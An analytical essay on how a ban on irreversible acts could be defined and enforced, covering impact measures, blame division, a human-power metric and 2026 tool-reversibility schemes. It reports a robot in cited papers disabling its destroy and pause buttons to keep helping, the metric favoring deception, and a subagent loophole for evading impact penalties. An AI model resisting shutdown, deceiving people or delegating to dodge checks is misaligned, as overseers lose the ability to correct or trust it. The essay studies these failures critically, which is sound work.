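Parfit also gave up the appeal to groups. In *What We Together Do* (1988), he compared people whose acts are each sufficient for a bad outcome to people in a flat valley, where no one can reach higher ground by moving alone. He still thought a group could act wrongly, but he held that only individuals make decisions and that each should act on what they have reason to expect from the others. On this view, a company that saw a 90 per cent chance of its rival releasing a fungus would give its own release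 an expected score of 0.05.

The enforcer can stop both companies' acts, so it doesn't have to choose one. Its main difficulty is that forty actors can form about a trillion groups, so it would have to consider only groups of actors whose acts affect the same feature.

### Dividing the loss into shares

*Shapley values* (2019) proposes a different answer to the paradoxes of comparing the world with and without one person. An actor's Shapley value is the amount they add to the loss when they join, averaged over every order in which the actors could join one at a time. In the fungus case, whichever company joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so the average is 0.25 each. In the vault case, the second owner to join adds the whole loss, and the average is again 0.25 each. The shares always add up to the total loss, and a bystander's share is zero.

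Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility that doesn't have to add up to a fixed total across actors. It is 1/(N + 1), where N is the fewest changes needed to make the outcome depend on this actor alone. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) applies it to an election won by 11 votes to 0. Five voters would have to switch sides before any one of the remaining votes was decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. By the same formula, each fungus company's responsibility is 1/2, and each vault owner's is 1.

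The table shows each actor's score under five methods. The last column extends the fungus case to a hundred companies, any one of which could wipe out the plant. The score for degree of responsibility is the actor's degree of responsibility multiplied by the loss.

| Method | Two fungus companies | Two vault owners | A hundred fungus companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others act as they did | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
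| Others hold back | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Smallest group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

Dividing the loss among those who cause it encourages evasion. A company planning to release a fungus could cut its score from 0.5 to 0.005 by persuading ninety-nine others to do the same. Shapley values can also understate a decisive act. Once one owner has burned its vault, the other alone determines whether the plant survives, but an equal division still gives each owner a score of 0.25, so an enforcer that prohibited scores above 0.3 would allow both fires.

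In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) developed a way to divide blame among robots. In one example, warehouse robots carrying large shelves block a narrow corridor together, though none would block it alone. A central monitor calculates a joint penalty and divides it among the robots according to how much each could have reduced the penalty by itself. Rustagi and Saisubramanian rejected Shapley values partly because calculating them for a few hundred robots would take too long.

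Rustagi and Saisubramanian's formula adds the same fixed amount to every robot's contribution before dividing the penalty, to keep the shares from becoming negative. In the fungus case, this gives each company 0.25. But if a third company released only a harmless dye, all three would get equal shares, because none of them could have saved the plant alone. They also put the robots' tasks ahead of avoiding side effects, whereas a ban would have to put preventing the loss first.

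The smallest-group comparison is the only method in the table that catches every case, but it could make ordinary choices illegal. Suppose 900 families speak a language that will survive only if at least 500 of them keep teaching it to their children, and all 900 stop. Any 500 of them could have saved it, so every family belongs to a smallest group and has broken the ban.

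## Deciding whose abilities count

Reachability and attainable utility both describe what one agent could do under its best policy. A gridworld has only one such agent, so nobody has to choose whose abilities to measure. In a society, the same event can look reversible or irreversible depending on whether the agent is a citizen, a government or humanity as a whole. The 900 families, for example, could have kept their language alive together, but no family could have done so alone.

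### Humanity as a single agent

Suppose a general seizes a country of ten million people and abolishes elections. The regime would collapse if a million people stopped work on the same day, but anyone who strikes alone goes to prison. If the agent is the whole population, its best policy for restoring elections is a general strike. The state with free elections then has an undiscounted reachability of 1, so the coup's irreversibility score is zero. Most tyrannies depend on soldiers, officials and workers who could all refuse to cooperate, so this version of the measure would treat them as reversible. It would still count extinction as irreversible, because no amount of cooperation can undo it.

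A drafter could instead treat each citizen as a separate agent and hold everyone else's behavior fixed. The coup then looks irreversible because no citizen can end it alone, but an unpopular parking fee looks irreversible for the same reason.

AI police make the choice harder. If the machines that enforce a constitution are part of the agent, even their rule counts as reversible, because the agent's best policy has them all disobey at once. If they are part of the environment, their rule may be permanent. Human citizens can raise the same difficulty. MacAskill's essay for Forethought suggests that the subjects of a dictator after AGI would probably support the regime because someone would have designed them to, so they would never want to strike even though they physically could.

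### Definitions based on likely outcomes

Ord's *The Precipice* describes lock-in as making key aspects of civilization's future "almost impossible to change". In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject this wording because it requires specifying which entities have which options. That is often difficult, for example when people have created some of those entities to dislike certain changes.

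In their own definition, there is notable uncertainty before a lock-in event about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability. The probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of similar civilizations.

Before the general's coup, this observer might give free elections a 60 per cent chance of existing in a thousand years. Afterwards the figure might be 2 per cent. The general strike is still possible, but people are unlikely to attempt it, so it hardly affects the second figure. Rulers who could change course but never do are a central case of lock-in for MacAskill, and he calls this the best definition he knows. He adds that it has no sharp boundary, since it sets no threshold for "notable" uncertainty.

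The definition has a serious drawback as the basis for a ban, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge. It doesn't distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess from a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind. A long reflection is supposed to produce the thoughtful society. If ten billion people slowly came to agree on what is worth having, the range of likely futures would shrink, so by this definition they would lock in more than an erratic dictator who might do anything. A ban on lock-in would therefore forbid them to finish reaching agreement.

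They also suggest that institutions might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. A ban could likewise forbid anything that narrowed the future by other means. But it would have to specify whose votes and reflection count, which again raises the question of whose abilities matter.

### Acting through someone else

The original measures score an agent's effect on its own abilities. If a ban scored each actor this way, people could get around it by delegating. Armstrong worked through this problem in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* in February 2020. His gridworld resembles the one where a robot blocked itself from moving south. It has a reward for reaching a blue button and a penalty tied to a red one.

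The robot starts eight steps from the red button. It is penalized for any increase in its ability to reach that button, compared with the inaction baseline. To avoid the penalty, it would have to take a long detour to the blue button. But it can assemble three loose parts beside it into a helper, which takes the short route and presses the blue button. Even when the helper is one step from the red button, the penalty is zero, because the formula counts only what the robot itself could do, and the robot is still eight steps away.

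This works only if the builder gives up control of the helper. If the helper obeyed when the builder shouted "go south", the builder could get the red button pressed almost at once, and the penalty would return.

Delegation doesn't hide a loss of ability in the same way. In another version, the builder has to give its own legs to the helper and can then no longer reach the red button. A penalty for lost ability therefore applies unless the helper follows the builder's orders. *Low impact agency* concludes more generally that creating subagents may get around a rule against gaining an ability but doesn't get around a rule against losing one.

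Neither kind of rule works with the stepwise inaction baseline. The builder programs the helper to wait for two turns, so that switching it on changes nothing immediately. The builder then does nothing, so its action always matches the no-op and its penalty stays at zero whatever the helper does. Inaction rollouts help somewhat, because the builder really is doing nothing and so the prediction includes the helper's behavior, but they don't close the loophole for gains. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) described the mathematical problem of proving safety properties for creating and controlling subagents as still largely open.

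The faction that wanted to abolish the courts could use this loophole by setting up a foundation run by AI systems, giving it money and a purpose, and then cutting all ties with it. The foundation could then abolish the courts without increasing the faction's own abilities. Holding people responsible for the agents they control wouldn't help, because the faction would no longer control the foundation. Keeping a register of agents wouldn't be enough either, since Armstrong notes that a rolling boulder could do the helper's job.

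A ban could avoid the problem by scoring an act's effect on what people in general can do, instead of what the actor can do. Setting up the foundation is an act, so any resulting loss in other people's abilities would count, whether or not the faction still gives the orders.

### Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham's human power metric measures the power of people in general. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, from August 2026, builds the metric in four steps for an AI system that doesn't know what anyone wants. The system needs a model of how the world works and of how people would behave given various goals.

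The calculation begins with one person and one possible goal. A goal is a set of states that would satisfy it, and the person's ability to attain it from state s is

C(s) = 1 if s satisfies the goal, and otherwise γ × E[C(next state)]

C is 0 if the world reaches a final state that doesn't satisfy the goal. E is an average over what might happen, given how the person would probably pursue the goal, what other people would probably do, and what the AI system will do. C is therefore the chance that the person would succeed, discounted for delay. It resembles reachability, but uses predicted behavior instead of the best policy. Under the general, a citizen who wanted elections would have a C close to 0, because the model would predict that few others would strike.

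Individual power combines all of a person's possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

As with empowerment, a certain choice among eight goals is worth three bits. The parameter ζ is greater than 1, so reliable choices count for more. At the suggested value of 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit, while a choice between two coin tosses with four possible outcomes in total is worth zero bits.

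The third step combines everyone alive at one moment into a total:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The amount each person adds to the sum measures how powerless they are. It is 1 for someone with no choices and shrinks towards 0 as their power grows. Because of the minus sign, a smaller sum gives a higher total. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the measure favors those with the least power.

Finally, long-term power covers the present and every later moment:

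L = −log₂ E[(2^(−ηP₀) + δ2^(−ηP₁) + δ²2^(−ηP₂) + …)^ρ]

Pₖ is the total after k steps, and δ is a second discount factor. With a larger η, the measure penalizes periods when people have little power more heavily, and with a larger ρ, it penalizes uncertainty more heavily. The AI system favors actions that lead to a high L but doesn't always take the best one. This is partly a precaution, because Heitzig and Potham expect the measure to miss some important aspects of power.

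They derive most of these formulas from axioms. The ones in this table matter most for a ban.

| Axiom | What it requires | Effect on a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every state satisfies at least one possible goal | Nobody's power falls below zero bits |
| Neutrality | Only how attainable the goals are matters, not which goals they are | A new option can replace a lost one |
| Unreachable goal invariance | Adding a goal the person can't attain changes nothing | Listing long-lost things doesn't dilute a new loss |
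| Composition additivity | Power over two unrelated matters adds up | Individual power is a logarithm |
| Disempowerment focus | Adding an all-powerful person leaves the total unchanged | A ruler's gains count for almost nothing |
| Inequality aversion | Moving power from a stronger to a weaker person raises the total | Concentrating power lowers the score |
| Limited trade-off | Some losses to one person outweigh any gain to an equally powerful person | Some individual losses have no price |

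Heitzig and Potham prove that their full set of axioms determines the formulas for individual power and for the total, apart from the parameters. The axioms allow several formulas for goal attainment, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

The measure can distinguish a seizure of power from a new vaccine, which AUP could not do. Suppose ξ is 1 and 1,000 people have ten bits of power each. If a coup raises one of them to 20 bits and lowers the rest to nine, the total falls by about one bit. If a vaccine instead raises everyone to 11 bits, the total rises by one bit.

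### The ten features again

Suppose we treat the invented society with ten features as a single person who can settle every feature, and count each of the 1,024 combinations as a goal. Each permanent loss then counts as one bit, as it does with empowerment, so the score no longer saturates as losses accumulate. Adding long-lost features to the description also no longer makes the next loss look small.

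Some older problems remain. Because of neutrality, a government could still offset the end of free elections with a city on Mars. If supporters of the minority language split it into five features, its death would count as a loss of five bits, while the loss of the stable climate would count as only one. Heitzig and Potham warn that people could manipulate the list of goals in this way. They suggest making every possible state a goal, but then the same dispute would arise over how to describe the states.

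Treating the society as one person creates a less obvious problem. No ordinary citizen decides whether a country has free elections. Before the coup, that citizen's C is 1 for the goal of having elections and 0 for the goal of having none. After the coup, these values are reversed. The citizen's power is the same in both cases, so the end of free elections counts as no loss unless it also takes away things people can do for themselves, such as publish a newspaper or leave the country.

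In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest instead measuring the collective power of groups to attain collective goals. This would count elections as something citizens can bring about together. But if the model predicts that ten million people who all want elections would manage to strike, the coup counts as reversible again. The score would depend on a forecast of how well people who agree can act together under a regime that tries to stop them.

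The forecast also has to allow for what other people want. The measure averages other people's behavior over all the goals they might have, even in a population designed to love its ruler. It would therefore overestimate the help a dissenter there could expect. Heitzig and Potham mention that a system could give more weight to more likely goals. That would correct the forecast, but it would also let the system ignore goals that a ruler had bred out of people.

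### A key and a locked door

The August 2025 companion paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier form of the measure in a small gridworld. A person wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door they couldn't open. The robot didn't know this goal. It treated every open square as somewhere the person might want to go, and it was rewarded only for the person's power.

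The robot first learned how the person would behave for each possible goal, then learned which of its own actions increased the person's power. Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, ξ to 1 and both discount factors to 0.99, and trained the robot five times from different random seeds. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

This shows that a robot can learn to be useful without guessing what someone wants. The experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test how the measure trades one person's power against another's. It also rewarded the robot for adding options, while a ban on irreversible acts has to stop people from removing them.

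The two papers also calculate how such a robot would behave in simple situations, and some of the results are relevant to irreversible acts. The robot asks for confirmation before obeying an order, because the person may have made a mistake and because waiting keeps the choice open. If the person errs 10 per cent of the time, the robot asks twice under the 2025 formula. It asks only once under the 2026 formula, which also discounts for the delay before a successful order. The robot eventually obeys, since refusing forever would take the choice away.

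In another case, a robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. The person can attain about 100 goals while awake but only one in a coma, staying alive. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot would hand over the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at each step were below about one in a million. An enforcer with the same objective might interfere with irreversible decisions that affect only the person who makes them.

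The robot may also deceive people. In one example, two people can each cooperate or defect. If they predict each other correctly, one is sure to attain their goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If the robot convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each has a three-in-four chance. The measure scores the outcome with deception higher. A tendency to deceive would be a poor trait in an enforcer during a period devoted to honest argument.

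### One person's last choice

A person with one bit of power has a single yes-or-no choice left. Heitzig and Potham prove that taking it away can't be justified by any gain to k other people who start with one bit each, provided that

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

The proof compares the sums of powerlessness before and after the change. Before it, each of the k + 1 people adds 2^(−ξ), so the sum is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ), which is at most 1 if the condition holds. Afterwards, the person with no choices alone adds 1, and everyone else still adds a positive amount, however powerful they become. The sum now exceeds 1, so it has risen and the total has fallen.

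The 2025 experiment used a ξ of 1, which gives this protection against only one other person. With 8 billion others, taking away one person's last choice would raise the total if each of the others gained about two ten-billionths of a bit. Protecting that person no matter how much the others gain requires a ξ of at least log₂(8 billion + 1), or about 33.

A value that high causes a different failure. Suppose 8 billion people have ten bits each and one more person is in a permanent coma with none. The person in the coma adds 1 to the sum, and everyone else combined adds almost nothing. If the 8 billion then lost eight of their ten features forever, the total would fall by less than a billionth of a bit. Losing a ninth would lower it by about 0.95 bits. Without the person in the coma, losing all nine would lower the total by 297 bits.

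Someone will always have no choices, so a ban with ξ at 33 would allow nearly everyone else to lose nearly everything. With ξ at 1, the nine losses would lower the measure by about nine bits even with the coma patient present, but no individual would have much protection. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. A drafter might do better to protect such rights with a separate rule than to use ξ both to protect individuals and to count losses across the population.

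### Births, deaths and an empty world

The total adds up powerlessness over a set of people, and in Heitzig and Potham's model that set never changes. A ban lasting thousands of years would need a rule for who belongs to the set. The obvious rule is to count whoever is alive.

If N people have the same individual power, I, the total simplifies to

P = ξI − log₂ N

Doubling the population therefore lowers the total by one bit, which with ξ at 1 is the same drop as if everyone permanently lost one of the ten features. Every birth lowers the total, because even a very powerful person adds a little to the sum. With ξ at 33, a single newborn who can't yet choose anything would cut the total for 8 billion people with ten bits each from about 297 bits to zero.

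Every death raises the total for the same reason, and the deaths of the least powerful raise it most. As the last people die, the sum approaches zero and the total grows without limit. An empty world would score highest, so a ban that required a high total would favor extinction.

Dividing the sum by the number of people would remove the penalty for ordinary births. But the death of anyone with less power than average would still improve the score, and the formula would be undefined for a world with no people.

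The drafters could avoid the worst of this by fixing the population as everyone alive on the ban's first day and keeping the dead on the list with zero bits. For 8 billion people with ten bits each and ξ at 1, extinction would then lower the total from about −22.9 to −32.9. But unless people lived much longer than they do now, everyone on the list would be dead within about 120 years. The total would then stay at its minimum for the rest of the reflection, whatever happened to their descendants.

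The drafters could instead fix the number of places, say at 8 billion, and count each empty place as a person with no choices. This would protect later generations, but couples who decided to have fewer children would lower the score. Somebody would also have to decide who may fill a place. MacAskill thinks most future beings will probably be AI systems that people have designed, and if those systems were eligible, a government could fill the empty places with machines. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that population ethics and the question of who counts as human are likely to cause trouble in very large settings, but doesn't resolve either.

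Even with a fixed list, extinction can score higher than survival if it is a final state in the model, because the formula for long-term power adds up powerlessness over time and stops at a final state. A lower total gives a higher score. Suppose η, ρ and ξ are 1, the yearly discount factor is 0.9999, and this year's powerlessness is one unit. Surviving forever with ten bits each then adds up to 10,000 units. Extinction next year adds up to about 1,025, because the sum covers only this year and one terrible year. If the dead world instead continues forever in the model, extinction adds up to about 10 million units and scores far worse than survival. Heitzig and Potham model the coma in this second way, as a state that keeps repeating.

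### An enforcer that protects itself

Heitzig and Potham also worked out whether their robot would let people switch it off. They gave it a pause button, which people can press again to restart it, and a destroy button. The robot can disable either one. Both buttons give people extra choices, which count as power, but using either button takes away the robot's help.

In the 2025 calculation, the person can attain 100 goals with the robot's help, and the robot puts the chance of the person pressing each button at 1 per cent per step. The robot disables the destroy button but leaves the pause button working in almost every case. If the expected chance of destruction falls to 0.1 per cent, it leaves the destroy button working too, but only when the person could attain at least 92 of the 100 goals without the robot. In a simulation in the 2026 paper, the robot also disabled the pause button when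 it expected people to use the button too often. The threshold in the case tested was about a 1 in 11 chance per step.

The robot's reasoning, that a pause is temporary but destruction removes its help forever, also underlies a ban on irreversible acts. The robot therefore leaves the destroy button working mainly when it expects nobody to press it. An AI enforcer with the same objective would resist abolition most strongly when people had come to depend on it and had decided they no longer wanted it.

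Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this behavior is undesirable, because the robot resists only when doing so increases human power as they measure it. That defense is weak for an enforcer, because the same measure can favor deceiving people and can rate an empty world above a full one. People would therefore need to be able to shut the enforcer down when its calculations were wrong.

They suggest making the system assume that, at each step, it has a small probability of breaking down or starting to work against human power. This would give it a reason to keep people from becoming too dependent on it. Drafters could also use the measure only to judge acts, without making a high score the enforcer's goal. The enforcer would then have less reason to defend itself, but abolishing it could still count as a forbidden loss if people relied on its help. The ban would therefore need an explicit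 right to shut the enforcer down, whatever the score.

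## Turning a score into an enforceable rule

A measure gives the enforcer only a number for each proposed act, no matter whose abilities it covers. The drafters still have to decide what follows from that number. In the side-effects experiments, it served as a penalty that a large enough benefit could outweigh, but a ban needs some limits that hold however large the benefit is.

### Eggs, vases and reservoirs

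*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* illustrates the difference between a constraint and a penalty with two tasks. In the first, an agent crossing a room can walk into a vase or go around it. In the second, an agent must break eggs to make an omelette. A constraint that the starting state must stay reachable protects the vase, but it also forbids the omelette, no matter how valuable the omelette is. A penalty can protect the vase and allow the omelette, because walking into the vase saves only a few steps, while the whole task depends on breaking the eggs.

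A society can face choices like the omelette, where reaching a goal requires an irreversible act. For example, a region running out of water might be able to build a reservoir only by flooding the one valley where a certain plant grows. A penalty on irreversible acts would allow the reservoir if enough people needed the water, while a constraint would forbid it however many did.

This flexibility makes a penalty unsuitable for catastrophes. Relative reachability never exceeds 1, so the penalty never exceeds its weight, β. The largest weight the DeepMind team tried was 300. At that weight, causing human extinction would incur a penalty of just under 300 points, so the rule would permit it for anyone who expected to gain 301.

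The scaled version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) has a similar ceiling, because the penalty for losing every auxiliary ability is exactly λ. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent lost them all. The goal was worth one point, and Turner and colleagues found that agents with λ above 1 never went to it. At the default λ of 0.67, the point outweighed the penalty for losing all future abilities, and this trade was harmless because the game restarts.

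### Why experiments can't set the weight

There may be no weight that makes a penalty work like a limit. Lindner and colleagues explain that the weight can be read as a Lagrange multiplier, meaning the value at which the best plan under the penalty is also the best plan under some constraint. *Position* (2025) shows that such a value need not exist when training neural networks. The same problem arises in a small example.

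| Plan | Benefit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Modest project | 3 | 5 |
| Catastrophic project | 10 | 10 |

If the rule caps losses at 5, the modest project is the best one allowed. Under a penalty, each plan is worth its benefit minus the weight times its loss, and no weight selects the modest project. Doing nothing is best at any weight above 1, and the catastrophic project is best at any weight below 1.

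Lowering the weight gradually, as Krakovna suggested, wouldn't help here, because the first thing the agent did would be the catastrophic project. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagined a designer who takes a million small steps through weights at which the AI does nothing, then skips over a safe range. Lindner and colleagues add that other common tuning methods have the same weakness.

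In an essay on the website TurnTrout, Turner worked out when gradual tuning would be safe. Suppose every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the reasonable plans differ in usefulness by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the agent starts choosing a reasonable plan, the designer could make the penalty three times weaker before a catastrophe became the agent's best choice. The starting point must also be safe, so Turner suggests beginning with an allowance about equal to the impact of making one paperclip.

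Relative reachability can't provide the tenfold gap if a reasonable plan means losing even one yes-or-no feature. In the society with ten features, losing one scores 0.5, and losing everything scores less than twice that.

The published experiments didn't need such a guarantee because their environments could be reset. If an agent pushed a box into a corner or broke a vase, the damage was gone in the next episode. The DeepMind team chose its weights by trial and error over thousands of episodes. Turner and colleagues trained their agents for 6,000 episodes per trial, the first 4,000 with random exploration. A society that set its weight too low might find out only through a loss it couldn't reverse.

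Drafters have to choose a limit too, but they can debate it directly because it refers only to the loss. A penalty's effect also depends on how much each actor stands to gain, which nobody can predict for the next 10,000 years.

Neither a weight nor a limit can correct a poor measure. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of its waste. It might choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. If the penalty's weight were high enough, the AI would shut the plant down, and if the weight were lower, the AI could produce more poison. A limit on the mass of waste would have the same fault.

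*Low impact agency* says that it is an open problem how to use a penalty as a constraint, even if the penalty is correct. It suggests forbidding high-impact acts only when their value is low or very uncertain. That would allow the reservoir, but it would also give anyone planning a forbidden act a reason to claim that its value was high and certain.

### How long is permanent?

The discount factor determines how long a loss must last to count as permanent. The table gives the reachability of a state that people are certain to recover after a given time.

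| Yearly discount factor | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | almost 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A ban might treat a state as lost when its reachability falls below 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, this forbids anything that takes more than 298 years to undo. With a factor of 0.999, the cut-off is nearly 3,000 years. The drafters would be setting a time limit on recovery, though few readers of the ban would recognize it.

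The score also combines delay with risk. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, a certain recovery in 298 years has a reachability of 0.05, and so does a one-in-twenty chance of immediate recovery with no chance later. Someone worried about permanent loss would much prefer the long wait. A clearer rule would set the probability and the deadline separately, for example a 99 per cent chance of recovery within 500 years.

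Climate scientists also define irreversibility relative to a period of time. The World's *The climate word of the day is ‘irreversible’* (2014) reports the definition in the fifth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. A changed state is irreversible on a given timescale if natural processes would take significantly longer to undo the change than it took to happen. By this definition, most climate change caused by carbon dioxide is irreversible, because the gas stays in the atmosphere for so long.

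The IPCC's definition counts only natural recovery, while reachability assumes that people do whatever would restore the state soonest. If machines could remove the carbon dioxide within a century, the earlier climate might be highly reachable even though the warming was irreversible in the IPCC's sense. The IPCC's version is safer for a ban in this respect, since it doesn't rely on anyone building the machines. But it works best for slow changes. Pruning the walnut tree takes an hour and regrowth takes three years, so a ban that compared those two times would forbid pruning. To avoid this, the ban would need to compare the regrowth time with a fixed period.

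*The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a literature review, finds that researchers sometimes use "irreversible" in an absolute sense, to mean a final end, and sometimes relative to a period or an area of interest. Area also matters to a ban on irreversible acts, because a plant that disappears from one valley may survive in the next.

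The end of the long reflection is an obvious deadline, because people need their options back by the time they choose. If the reflection lasted 10,000 years, the rule would allow a loss in the first year that took 5,000 years to repair, but forbid a loss in year 9,990 that took twenty years to repair. The early loss might still ruin the reflection, since a society that spent 5,000 years without free elections would hardly be thinking freely. Anything the reflection depends on would need a much shorter deadline.

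### A thousand small losses

A limit on each act doesn't limit the total loss. Suppose a rule bans any act that removes more than 1 per cent of the remaining options. A thousand successive acts that each remove 0.1 per cent of what remains would all be legal, but together they would leave about 37 per cent of the original options. Someone who wanted to remove 10 per cent could also do it legally by splitting the loss across eleven acts.

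This happens because the stepwise inaction baseline compares each act with the world that earlier acts have left behind. A fixed starting date would reveal the total, but it would also count losses that nobody caused. The enforcer could instead go on comparing acts one at a time and keep a running account. If an act removes a share x of the remaining options, the enforcer would record

cost = −ln(1 − x)

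These penalties add up correctly. Each loss of 0.1 per cent adds about 0.001 to the total, so a thousand of them add about 1, and a total of 1 means that 37 per cent of the options remain.

The ban could then limit total losses over a long period. If a society were willing to lose 10 per cent of its options over 10,000 years, it could lose about 0.001 per cent a year. The enforcer would have to measure losses at least that small, and no forecast of a society's future is likely to be nearly that precise.

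Someone would also have to hold the budget. If ten billion people held equal shares, each share would be too small to use, at about a million-billionth of the remaining options per year. If people could sell their shares, a rich buyer could acquire enough to cause one large loss. Destroying options would then have a price, as it does under a penalty, but the budget would still cap the total loss.

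If governments held the shares, each would have a reason to use up its share before a later government could, and people born in the ninth millennium might be left with nothing. Giving each century a separate allowance would prevent this. The enforcer could also hold the whole budget and issue permits, but it would then have to decide whose projects deserved them, and the written definition was meant to limit its discretion.

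A budget works well for quantities such as ore or forest but badly for yes-or-no features, because losing any one of those features removes half the options, far more than the whole budget allows. The drafters could budget the quantities and forbid the loss of certain features outright, but they would then have to name those features.

### Sorting acts in advance

Another approach is to name the acts themselves. Several groups tried this in 2026 for AI agents that use software tools. Their schemes sort tool calls, such as sending an email, editing a file or booking a flight, by whether anyone can undo them.

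Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes, adapted from older work on databases:

- idempotent actions, which they define as leaving the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file
- reversible actions, which the agent can undo exactly, such as creating a file
- compensable actions, which it can make up for, such as sending an email that it can later correct
- irreversible actions, such as a settled payment

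They conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility." If a user changes the request after an irreversible action that conflicts with the new one, the agent can't fully satisfy it, however skilled it is. This follows from the definitions, and it would also apply to a civilization that changed its mind after a long reflection.

Zhai and colleagues tested the classes in 1,008 runs in which a user's request changed partway through. Their method went back only as far as the first costly action that conflicted with the new request. It scored 3.07 out of 5, against 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again, a difference that could be due to chance. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, while starting again discarded 11.41. The tools were simulated and already correctly labeled, so the experiment showed how much correct labels help but not how to get them.

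Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, did the labeling for 536 real tools.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect on the outside world | Act freely | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 |
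| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4 | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without authorization | 115 |

The budget in this scheme covers only acts that the agent can compensate for. The scheme puts any tool it doesn't recognize in R4. That is a sensible default for software, where a person can approve the call a moment later, but a society that forbade every act missing from its list would come to a halt. Waghmare and Sufi also put any deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4, since readers can't unread a message. A ban that copied this rule would forbid publishing, which a long reflection needs.

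Labeling proved difficult even for tools with a narrow purpose. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and rated 148. Only 75 of those ratings matched the original label, and 67 were higher. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen the result and who could restore the earlier state.

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their scheme to 2,158 recorded runs of an AI agent. In 29 of them, an attacker had succeeded and the harmful action was identifiable. The scheme would have required permission before all 29 of those actions, while a simpler rule about reading and writing would have required it before 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating web requests as possible leaks. In 1,209 harmless runs, the scheme would have required permission 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule.

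*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combines labels with a score. Experts write down how each tool's effects could be undone, and the system gives each planned series of actions a score from 0 to 1. It refuses a plan if the score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete way to undo the plan. In simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, this improved average task performance in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. The system often blocked returns and exchanges, and one model's average performance at the shop fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

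The airline gains may not have come from judging reversibility. When Kang and colleagues removed so many labels that the system refused almost every change, the model they tested gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full system. Task performance is also weak evidence of how much harm the system prevented.

POLAR's formula has the same gap as a limit on single acts. It gives a series of actions the score of its weakest step, so ten steps that each score 0.81 also pass as a series. If each step preserved 81 per cent of what was left, only 12 per cent would remain after all ten.

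### When undoing fails

A list that allows "reversible" acts relies on somebody reversing them. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, measured how often AI agents undo mistakes. They collected 129 mistakes that agents had made on their own, restored the situation just after each one, and let 12 models continue from there. The best model fully recovered in 16 per cent of its runs without help and in 27 per cent with repair guidance.

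Dokme and colleagues found a working fix for 57 of the mistakes, proved that 15 were impossible to fix, and couldn't tell for the other 57. Reachability assumes the best policy, so it would count all 57 fixable mistakes as reversible, even though no model ever corrected 12 of them. In nine cases, they could identify exactly when a fix became impossible. It was always at the mistaken action itself, so an enforcer that waited for signs of trouble would have acted too late.

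Undoing an act can also destroy what other people have done since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original file and erased the colleague's work. A society that restored an old border or an old law after fifty years would likewise undo what people had built on the new one. Reachability doesn't measure this loss, because the old state is still reachable.

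The name of an act may not reveal whether anyone can undo it. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't, and none recovered text from a more elaborate editor. "Closing a tab" would therefore be a poor entry on a list of irreversible acts. "Closing a school" might be no better, since the result depends on whether the language has other schools.

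### The point of commitment

American environmental law avoids part of this difficulty by focusing on when an agency commits itself. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency must prepare an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Large projects go through many stages, so courts have decided which stage requires the statement by looking for the point at which the agency makes an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment" of resources.

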